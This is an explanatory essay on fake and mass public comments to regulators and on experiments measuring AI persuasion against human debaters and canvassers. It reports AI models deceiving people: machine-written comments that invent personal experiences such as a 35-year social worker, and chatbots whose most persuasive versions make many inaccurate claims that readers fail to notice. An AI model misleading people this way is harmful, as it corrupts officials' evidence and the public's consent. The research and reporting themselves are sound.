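Two decisions show what such campaigns can and can't do. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), repealed its net neutrality rules. In 2025 Southern California's air regulator rejected new rules on gas heaters. In both cases businesses were opposing rules rather than seeking permits, but a developer waiting for a permit could try to influence a regulator in the same way.

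### How public comment works

US federal agencies write the detailed rules that put laws into effect. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to adopt or repeal a rule must usually publish a proposal and let interested people submit data, views and arguments. According to Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, the agency must then consider each relevant comment, and when it issues the final rule it must publish its analysis and justify its decisions in light of the comments. No single comment obliges the agency to change the rule.

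The Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both answered public comments in earlier federal jobs, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law focuses on the substance of each distinct argument. An engineer who finds a mistake in the agency's calculations can matter more than 100,000 people who send the same letter. Agencies may also disregard comments that are irrelevant, duplicated or clearly filed under a false name, such as the at least ten net neutrality comments filed in the name of Elvis Presley, who died in 1977.

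Comments are meant to inform the agency, which rarely knows everything about the people and businesses that a rule will affect. They work poorly as a vote because anyone can submit them, as often as they like and sometimes anonymously.

Large numbers of comments can still have an influence, because they attract news coverage and officials may read them as a sign of how much political trouble a rule will cause. Judge-Lord, who studies mass comment campaigns, finds in *Chapter 5 Conclusion* that agencies are more likely to address a concern about fairness when more people raise it, though they can address it without giving way to it. He also thinks pressure campaigns, taken as a sign of a coalition's wider lobbying, probably affect members of Congress.

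Campaigns have also become much larger. Marcum and Paine counted the comments that agencies published on Regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use. The annual average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, and a few proposals attracted most of the comments.

State and regional regulators follow their own procedures. Some have boards that include elected politicians, who may care a lot about how many people object.

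### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

The FCC's net neutrality rules barred internet providers from slowing down or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster speeds. The industry sued to stop the rules and lost (Arbel, 2021). When the FCC proposed to repeal them in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021, New York's Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of those comments were fake.

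About half of the fake comments supported repeal. Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million of them, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents each. The coalition hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketing, which were supposed to recruit real commenters with prizes such as gift cards. Three companies that later settled with the Attorney General supplied some 5.4 million comments, all or nearly all of them fraudulent, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*.

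The other fakes mostly supported net neutrality. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that one college student in California had apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them.

Weiss describes how one campaign produced 1.3 million comments by synonym replacement, which doesn't require a language model. Its program split each sentence into parts and chose each part from a short list of phrases with similar meanings, so one comment began "I strongly" and the next "I want to". With eight parts and three choices for each, a single sentence has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Every version has the same structure, which let researchers identify the fakes afterwards.

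The fake comments probably did not change the result. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already supported repeal (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021), and the commission voted for it 3 to 2 in December 2017. The fraud was public knowledge by then. Two weeks before the vote, Pullen (2017) reported that the Attorney General's office had set up a website where people could check whether someone had used their names. The office turned to the public after the FCC failed to answer several requests for information.

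The genuine comments don't seem to have changed the result either. Text analysis cited by Weiss found only about 800,000 comments that were likely to be unique and authentic. By some estimates, more than 99% of those opposed repeal, but the commission still repealed the rules.

The broadband industry may have wanted public justification for repeal rather than a changed vote. Arbel reports that the campaign was meant to provide "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, and Law&Crime says that a large number of supportive comments would help Pai defend his position. Officials who have already made up their minds can cite such comments when journalists or members of Congress challenge them. This helps those officials, but it is a much weaker effect than persuading a regulator who would otherwise have refused.

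Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, which collected the comments, paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The Attorney General criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud and did not find that they had broken New York law. The settlements came more than three years after the vote.

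### Weiss's test with machine-written comments

Weiss wanted to know whether a language model could write comments without the structure that had exposed the net neutrality fakes. In October 2019 he sent machine-written comments to a real federal consultation. The consultation was part of the approval process for Idaho's request to add work-reporting requirements to its Medicaid health insurance programme.

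Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, which the AI company OpenAI had released that year, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states. He replaced the names of those states, their cities and their governors with Idaho's. The model then generated roughly 179,000 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.

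A program on an old laptop submitted the comments over four days, with random pauses between them. The website seems to have blocked the laptop after 897 comments, so Weiss sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. His program wrote 1,001 of the 1,810 comments, or 55.3%. He then told the agency which comments the program had written and withdrew them.

Weiss recruited readers online to test whether people could recognise the machine-generated comments. They first had to classify at least five of six easy examples correctly, and 108 of 198 people passed. Each of the 108 then judged 20 comments drawn at random from a pool of 100, half generated by the machine and half written by other commenters. On average they classified 49.63% correctly, about what guessing would produce.

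The test shows that a model far weaker than today's could fill a consultation with comments that ordinary readers could not identify as machine-written. It does not show how such comments would affect a decision, because Weiss withdrew them before they could influence one. He also chose the best half of the comments he reviewed, and the people he tested were paid online workers, not officials who handle comments every day.

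Most of the machine's arguments were ones people had made about other states' plans. Some resembled arguments that courts had relied on to block work requirements elsewhere. Such arguments can help an agency no matter who wrote them. Other comments described made-up experiences. In one, the writer claimed to have been a social worker for over 35 years and to have seen families struggle to keep appointments. An official who believed this would have false evidence about how the rule would work.

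Febrizio (2023), writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, thought it unlikely to cause new problems because agencies already had safeguards. By July 2026, however, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that AI-generated comments were making it harder for the tax authority, the IRS, to identify duplicates. The IRS had no policy on mass comments or on comments written with AI's help. The main advantage of AI for a campaign may therefore be variety, since fake comments were already cheap in 2017 but looked alike.

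### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent almost two years preparing two rules to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have had to meet rising targets for electric sales, reaching 90% by 2036, and pay a fee on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. In June 2025 its board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

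Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 messages against the rules through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. The main account of the campaign is the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

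CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If every message was genuine, about one in 25 of those people agreed to write.

The district's staff had doubts about the messages. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. According to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about one. Clevinger suggested to the Los Angeles Times that those three might have forgotten after nearly a year.

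The five replies are good evidence that some people's names appeared on messages they did not recognise, but they are too few to estimate how many of the roughly 20,000 messages were false. Even if the five had been a random sample of all the senders, the share who would disown their messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not a random sample, since people surprised to hear of a letter in their name may be more likely to answer. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

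It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the messages. After the Los Angeles Times published its article, Clevinger told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign. He said that other clients were using the tool, and that parts of the platform used AI for tasks such as describing a campaign on its web page. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly skeptical of this. Clevinger has an interest in denying that AI wrote the letters, but nobody has published evidence that he is wrong.

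### Whether the messages changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the messages had almost certainly influenced the board. They pointed out that the public usually sends fewer than half a dozen comments on an item. Klink made a stronger claim in a sponsored article in a trade magazine, saying the platform had "made the ultimate difference". But he and CiviClick both sell campaigns, so they gain customers if people believe this one worked.

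The vote was close enough for a modest influence to matter, since the rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted no had voted yes. But Klink himself described the messages as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Southern California Gas and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions, and had spread misleading information about the rules, according to Takemura. A board with elected members could reasonably give more weight to local governments than to emails from strangers.

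The reasons members gave do not show whether the campaign affected their votes. Janet Nguyen, who voted against the rules, said they would penalise people by raising the cost of household appliances. She could have formed that view from the messages, the local governments or the agency's own figures. The district's spokeswoman could not say whether the campaign had influenced the board.

The campaign's opponents may be right that it tipped the vote, but the evidence shows only that it could have. The board sent the proposals back to a committee without setting a date for a new vote, so the businesses that opposed the rules at least gained time.

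Many later accounts were more certain. The newspaper's headline first described an "AI-generated flood of comments" and now refers to comments from an AI-powered platform. Medina and Lardner (2026) responded to the first version in letters to the editor, published as *Lawmakers will likely take no action against AI-generated email campaigns*. Medina concluded that the emails represented the opinion of just one person, besides a couple of people who had confirmed theirs. In Poland, Spider's Web reported in the headline of *Tysiące głosów, ale nie od ludzi. Boty pogrzebały nowe przepisy* (2026) that bots had buried the new rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, wrote of at least 20,000 AI-generated comments. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) reported that a majority of respondents had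 disowned their comments, but did not mention that there were only five respondents. Testimony to California's legislature, recorded by CalMatters, also included the claim that AI wrote the comments.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

In a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, air regulators received dozens of emails against clean air rules through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. The group behind the emails, the Common Sense Coalition, is a project of a business association whose members include Chevron and other oil companies. Ten residents whose names appeared on the emails said they had not sent them, which is stronger evidence of false names than the South Coast replies provide. Takemura notes that AI may or may not have written the comments.

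The North Carolina campaign is the closest to the case of a developer seeking faster approval, because it supported a project, the expansion of a gas pipeline. CiviClick sent local officials emails in favour of the expansion. Two county commissioners replied to people they took for constituents and learned that those people had not written and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. An official can check a few dozen emails by replying to them, but cannot do this with 20,000.

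All three campaigns used paid consultants, lists of names and software. They show that companies that advertise AI now work to influence regulatory decisions, but not that machine-written text persuaded a regulator to decide differently.

### What California law forbids

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign for fraud. Takemura reported in the spring of 2026 that no formal investigation had begun, and none seems to have become public by December.

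California already had a law on bots (automated online accounts), but it fits this case badly. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving that person in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A board's vote on a rule is not an election. The law is also about bots that pretend to be people, whereas the South Coast complaint is that somebody used real people's names without their consent, which a human could do with an ordinary mailing list.

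State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill clarifying that AI systems do not count as a "person" or a "member of the public" under California's laws on public records and public participation. He said that AI-generated requests and comments were already overwhelming small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that such messages could drown out the actual public. The bill would help an agency that receives comments from a program acting alone, but it would do less about a resident who sends a letter written by software, since she is still a person. If Clevinger's denial is true, the bill would not apply to the South Coast messages.

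Another bill, AB 1736, bars organisations that employ lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support or opposition, and from writing to state officials under a fake identity or in someone's name without permission. It applies whether a person or a machine wrote the words. Nakano (2026) reports in *Legislative Update* that the state's political ethics commission sponsored the bill, and the governor signed it on 13 July 2026, according to a list of bills from the California State Assembly. It may not protect a regional body such as the South Coast district, because the district's board members may not count as state officials.

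### How half a million comments became 165,000

A comment count can be wrong even when nobody writes a fake comment, as a federal proposal showed in the summer of 2026. The White House Office of Management and Budget proposed letting political appointees decide which research the government funds. McKenzie (2026) reported that Regulations.gov showed 496,769 comments when the comment period closed on 13 July, and that news outlets treated the number as a measure of public interest.

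In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, Haddad and Marcum (2026) showed how easily anyone could inflate the count. People who attached a file to a comment could enter how many persons or organisations it represented, and the website added that number, up to 999,999, to the total. Haddad and Marcum tried this on an unrelated proposal about public land, and its count rose overnight from 310 to more than a million.

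They guessed that the true number of comments on the grants rule was close to the roughly 50,000 that the agency had already posted. The agency eventually posted 164,654, about three times their estimate and a third of the number reported in the news.

The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad (2026) discovered the change from archived copies of the site and described it in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. They also compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposals. The two numbers were close for most proposals but far apart for a few.

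| Proposal | Comments received | Comments posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Someone probably inflated the count |
| Wilderness on public land | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Haddad and Marcum's test |
| Maintenance order for one aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, but probably an inflated count |
| Federal protection of waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one letter to stand for many identical ones |

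The opposition was not invented, even though the total was inflated. Tech Policy Press published an analysis of about 51,000 of the posted comments, and 94% of them opposed the rule. Form letters made up only about 16% of all the comments, but a single form letter accounted for nearly nine in ten of the supportive ones. Anyone could learn this by reading the comments, regardless of the count on the website.

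In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asked the public how agencies should receive, publish and respond to comments. The request mentions algorithmic tools but not AI by name, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*. An earlier recommendation, published in the conference's *Adoption of Recommendations*, addresses mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The conference's advice is not binding, so each agency still chooses its own defences.

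### Which defences work, and what they cost real commenters

An agency can check that a commenter exists and agreed to the comment. The simplest check is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Weiss recommended one after his test, but it probably protects less now that AI models can interpret images, and it never stopped a paid worker from typing a stranger's name. A better check is to message the named person and count the comment only after she confirms it. That would have caught the false names in the Bay Area and North Carolina, unless the campaign controlled the addresses it supplied.

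Asking people to confirm that they wrote a comment works best when they send it. The South Coast staff asked afterwards, and 167 of the 172 people they contacted did not reply. Throwing out every unconfirmed message could have discarded many genuine ones. Nastri has said that the district is considering a secure portal for comments. This would avoid the problem, but each person would have to visit the portal and prove their identity. People who fear their employer or the immigration authorities may prefer not to comment. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, supports checks that a commenter is human but asks agencies to pay special attention to privacy and to people with disabilities.

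In August 2025 the General Services Administration switched off a Regulations.gov tool that had let organisations collect comments on their own websites and submit them for their supporters (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool*, 2025). People could still comment directly, but according to Common Dreams they now had to find the proposal by name or number, fill in a form, give personal details and solve a CAPTCHA. Skerry, in *No Comment*, argues that the change favours corporate lobbyists, who already know the website well. These extra steps may lead a nurse writing after a night shift to give up, even though a company with a legal department can complete almost any form.

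Some organisations could vouch for their supporters instead. In a reply to Haddad and Marcum, a researcher who had audited bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020 wrote that none of the inflated numbers he found came from a legitimate organisation, since such groups don't want an agency to catch them lying. He proposed letting only organisations with a tax number upload comments in bulk. This would spare their members the form, but it would exclude informal groups, such as neighbours who have just heard about a planned pipeline. It would also have done little about Broadband for America, a real organisation whose contractors made up people's consent.

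The easiest defence is to weigh the substance of comments instead of their number, and federal law already encourages agencies to do this. An agency that treats identical letters as one argument doesn't need to know whether 5,000 or 500,000 people sent them, so it has no reason to fear fakes that only add to the count. But if AI words every letter differently, staff have to read more of them to discover that the argument is the same. They also have to check claims of personal experience, which they can't judge on logic alone.

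A strict focus on the substance of comments makes many real commenters matter less. A person who writes only that she can't afford a new water heater has told the agency something true and important, but a lawyer's forty-page submission gives it much more to answer. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) describes how insiders dominated rule-making before it opened to large-scale participation. A strict focus on substance could bring back some of that dominance. It would also be hard to impose on elected board members, who have good reason to care how many voters are angry.

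Public hearings make false identities harder to use because someone has to appear and speak, and the Brennan Center recommends holding more of them. But hearings favour people who have free time and live nearby. The IRS holds its hearings in Washington and, according to the GAO, lets people elsewhere take part only by telephone.

A representative survey measures public opinion much better than letters do. The agency chooses whom to ask, so a campaign can't add 20,000 extra answers. If most of those chosen replied, a random sample of 1,000 people would estimate the share of Southern Californians who opposed the heater rules to within about three percentage points, regardless of the region's population. The South Coast district could have compared such an estimate with the messages before it voted.

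Surveys cost money and take weeks, and the wording of a question about fees or asthma can change the answer. They also give no extra weight to the people a rule affects most. An installer whose business depends on gas furnaces would count no more than someone who has never thought about them, and would probably not be in the sample at all. The Brennan Center's proposal partly deals with this by surveying people a programme is known to affect, such as those who receive a benefit. Even a perfect survey would protect an agency only from invented opinions, because if an AI campaign had really changed people's minds, the survey would record their new views.

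## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

Nobody knows whether AI-written text influenced the vote on gas heaters in Southern California. Researchers can more easily test whether AI can change an ordinary person's opinion, because they can randomly assign people to an AI or a human persuader and ask what they think before and after the conversation.

At the end of 2024, it was still unclear whether language models persuaded people significantly better than other people did, according to a research review by Jones and Bergen (2024), *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They gave two reasons why AI might make little difference. Advertisers and campaigners may already write messages that are about as persuasive as possible, and AI-written arguments on opposite sides may cancel each other out. Later experiments mostly relate to the first reason.

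### A contest against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports what is probably the hardest test of AI persuaders so far. A team from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and other institutions ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, collecting 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered each experiment, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

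Three of the experiments measured changes in opinion. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner for up to ten turns, and then rated the proposal again. Software randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, one of several leading AI models, or an AI that talked about something other than politics. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive effect is the average shift in agreement, in points, compared with participants who had the unrelated conversation.

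The researchers recruited several groups of human persuaders, most of them chosen for their skill. They began with 132 ordinary members of an online research panel. They then held a four-round tournament for 1,154 panel members and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary panel members competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

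| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI models shifted agreement by about 13 or 14 points. Before coaching, even the debaters achieved only about 60% of that. The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

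For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the participant, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but were only about one point more persuasive, which could be chance. The leads of 4.6 and 4.1 points in the table come from slightly different calculations. Calculated the same way, AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

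Someone with a controversial project would care most about the people who start out opposed. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

### Donations of real money

People can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured whether they would donate money. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers knew the cause well, since their firm had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

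In the opinion experiments, the researchers told the AI to supply as much information as it could. For this task, they told it to focus on what a donation would achieve, because earlier research had found that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act. A campaign that wants residents to attend a hearing or write to the council therefore can't assume that the chatbot best at changing their opinions will also get them to do so.

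The canvassers could persuade people only in writing and might have done better in person. The sums were also tiny. The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends from changing opinions to prompting a small generous act, but selling land or joining a drug trial is a much bigger decision.

### Why AI won: more words and more claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply and averaged 54 words, while the AI models replied in less than a second and averaged 294 words. To test whether speed and length explained AI's lead, the researchers made some of the models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep their messages about as short as a debater's. AI's lead over the coached debaters then fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

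The slowed models also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People apparently responded to the number of claims, whether or not they were true.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for AI's lead. The researchers did not randomly assign persuaders to make many or few claims, and slowing the models changed the length, speed and content of their messages at once. The debaters' results also don't fit the explanation perfectly. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached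 debaters and did no better. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, or the debaters may have had other strengths. Even so, when the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could not distinguish the remaining difference between people and AI from chance.

The chat format does not seem to persuade people by itself. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot simply listed such products first, which was not significantly more than with sponsored placement on an ordinary search page.

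If AI wins by producing more text faster, its lead will depend on the setting. The experiments barred human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. A real campaign could give its staff ready-made replies and recover some of the lost speed. An agency could limit the length of submissions, which would force a company with AI to choose its best points, as its opponents must.

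### False claims that nobody notices

Participants were very poor at noticing when a persuader gave them false information. Whether they thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, as much as from accurate ones. This raises the question of whether agreement based on such claims counts as consent. It also means that a campaign loses little with its audience by being careless about accuracy.

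Some AI models in the experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. An earlier and larger study by many of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of making chatbots more persuasive and checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims. The training methods and instructions that increased persuasion also tended to lower accuracy. A company that chose whichever version of a chatbot won over the most residents could therefore end up misleading them, even if nobody at the company had decided to lie.

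An official can check claims more thoroughly than a volunteer in a chat, but checking is slow. If each claim took five minutes to verify, the official would need about three hours for the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation, which the AI wrote in well under a minute.

### Most of the effect fades within months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the four experiments again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the proposals again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

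Hackenburg and colleagues had found a slower decline over a shorter period. A month after a conversation with the AI model GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so their results can't be combined to estimate a single rate of decline, but in both, most of the effect of one conversation appears to fade.

How much this fading matters to someone seeking approval depends on the timing. If a council votes on a known date, a company can campaign in the weeks before and benefit from most of the immediate effect. The permit remains valid even when residents drift back to their old opinions. But if an application waits two years with no decision date, the company has to keep renewing the effect or start late and risk missing the vote. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

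### How many people a campaign would have to reach

These figures describe people who had a conversation, and most people in a real population would not have one. Suppose 10% of a town's adults talk to a persuasive AI and the others hear nothing about it. Average agreement across the town would immediately rise by about 1.3 points (a tenth of 12.9). Five to ten months later, it would be only about 0.2 points higher than if nobody had talked to the AI. To keep the average one point higher for that long, the AI would have to talk to more than half of the town's adults.

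The average shift in agreement also doesn't measure how many people would change their vote. A resident who moves from 20 to 33 on the scale still opposes the project, while one who moves from 45 to 58 now supports it. The same average shift could decide a referendum if many people are near the middle, but make almost no difference if opinions are firm.

Reaching even 10% would be hard. The conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants received about £12 an hour. In a town of 100,000 adults, paying 10,000 people for 14 minutes each at that rate would cost £28,000, plus the cost of finding them. A campaign that didn't pay people would have to keep their attention some other way. Everyone in these experiments had also agreed to take part, unlike the Reddit users on whom other researchers secretly tested AI-written arguments. People who would never volunteer for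 such a conversation may respond differently.

A less persuasive message can shift average opinion just as much if it reaches more people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from a similar model, which implies that the message alone shifted opinions by about seven points. If 20% of the town read such a message, average agreement would rise by 1.4 points, slightly more than if 10% had the conversation. This probably overstates the message's effect, since paid participants read more carefully than people who get a leaflet at home. But leaflets and advertisements existed long before AI, and a campaign that already reaches most households with them may gain little from a chatbot that few people want to talk to.

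### Tailored persuasion adds little so far

Many people who worry about AI persuasion expect it to exploit personal data. The best-known evidence for this comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people had ten-minute online debates about American social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

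When GPT-4 had this profile, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without profiles. This means that when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the profile was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. Without the profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human opponent's, a difference that could be chance. Having the profile did not detectably make human opponents more persuasive.

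The effect of the profile is measured by comparing GPT-4 with it to GPT-4 without it. The original article reported a significant difference, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected odds of persuasion were 48.7% higher with the profile, with a margin of error from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with the profile persuaded people better than human opponents did, but not that the profile was the reason.

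The experiment had only about 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to measure a small benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments large enough to measure one, in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. They tested three ways of tailoring: telling the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training a model on personal data, and having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could, about five times as much as tailoring added.

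These two results are compatible, since the corrected debate study's wide margin of error includes small effects as well as large ones. The settings also differed. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not win by supplying many facts, and a well-chosen argument may have mattered more. Even without a profile, a model can respond to what a person writes, so any conversation may already provide some of the benefit of tailoring.

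Studies from 2026 have not settled how tailoring and tone affect AI's persuasiveness. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, an AI assistant argued against expert advice in a fictional situation. The assistant became less persuasive when it either framed its message around the participant's interests and background or adopted a warm tone, but more persuasive when it did both. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that AI outperformed people at soliciting donations across different levels of tailoring. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), the evidence remains mixed, and results may vary partly with the kind of decision and what the profile contains. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much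 they gave to charity.

In theory, tailoring should help. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a sender who knows something about the recipient has more options than one who doesn't. It therefore considers it more useful to ask which kind of tailoring works best, and by how much, than whether tailoring helps. The sender can always ignore the profile, so in principle having it can't do any harm. In practice, a model can use personal information clumsily and do worse than it would have without it, as the experiment with 407 people shows.

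These experiments involved members of the public and used fairly general information about them. A planning officer's published decisions show which arguments she has accepted before, and that is far more useful to an applicant than her age or education. None of the experiments tested this kind of tailoring, so the small average benefit of 0.43 points may be a poor guide to how well it would work on an official.

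### Telling people that AI wrote the message

Several laws and proposals would require a label on AI-generated content. People mostly don't seem to give less weight to written policy arguments when they know an AI wrote them, so labels may do little to protect them from this kind of AI persuasion.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as importing medicines. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy shifted by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label did about as well as those without a label, and about one point worse than those with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the people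 who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the similar results weren't simply due to disbelief. Older people, though, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

The label described the AI as an expert, which may have made it more credible. The researchers had also removed factual errors from the messages and chosen policies on which few people hold strong opinions. A blunter label on a message about a bitter local dispute might have more effect. The results also reflect what Americans thought of AI in 2024, which may have changed.

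Labels seem to matter more for other kinds of content. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe what the images implied. A medical review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, cites research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also cites a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations weakened their belief in the theories, especially when they thought they were talking to a human. An argument about importing medicines can be sound whoever wrote it, but readers have good reason to care who produced an image presented as a record of something that happened, or health advice, which depends on trust in the adviser.

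A disclosure rule would therefore do little to reduce the effect of a well-argued AI message on a voter. Officials could still learn from the disclosure that a letter about someone's personal experience came from a machine, which matters a great deal for testimony. The rule would not reveal who paid for the message, and the Even the Score campaign for flibanserin rarely mentioned its funders.

### Can AI persuade people to act against their own interest?

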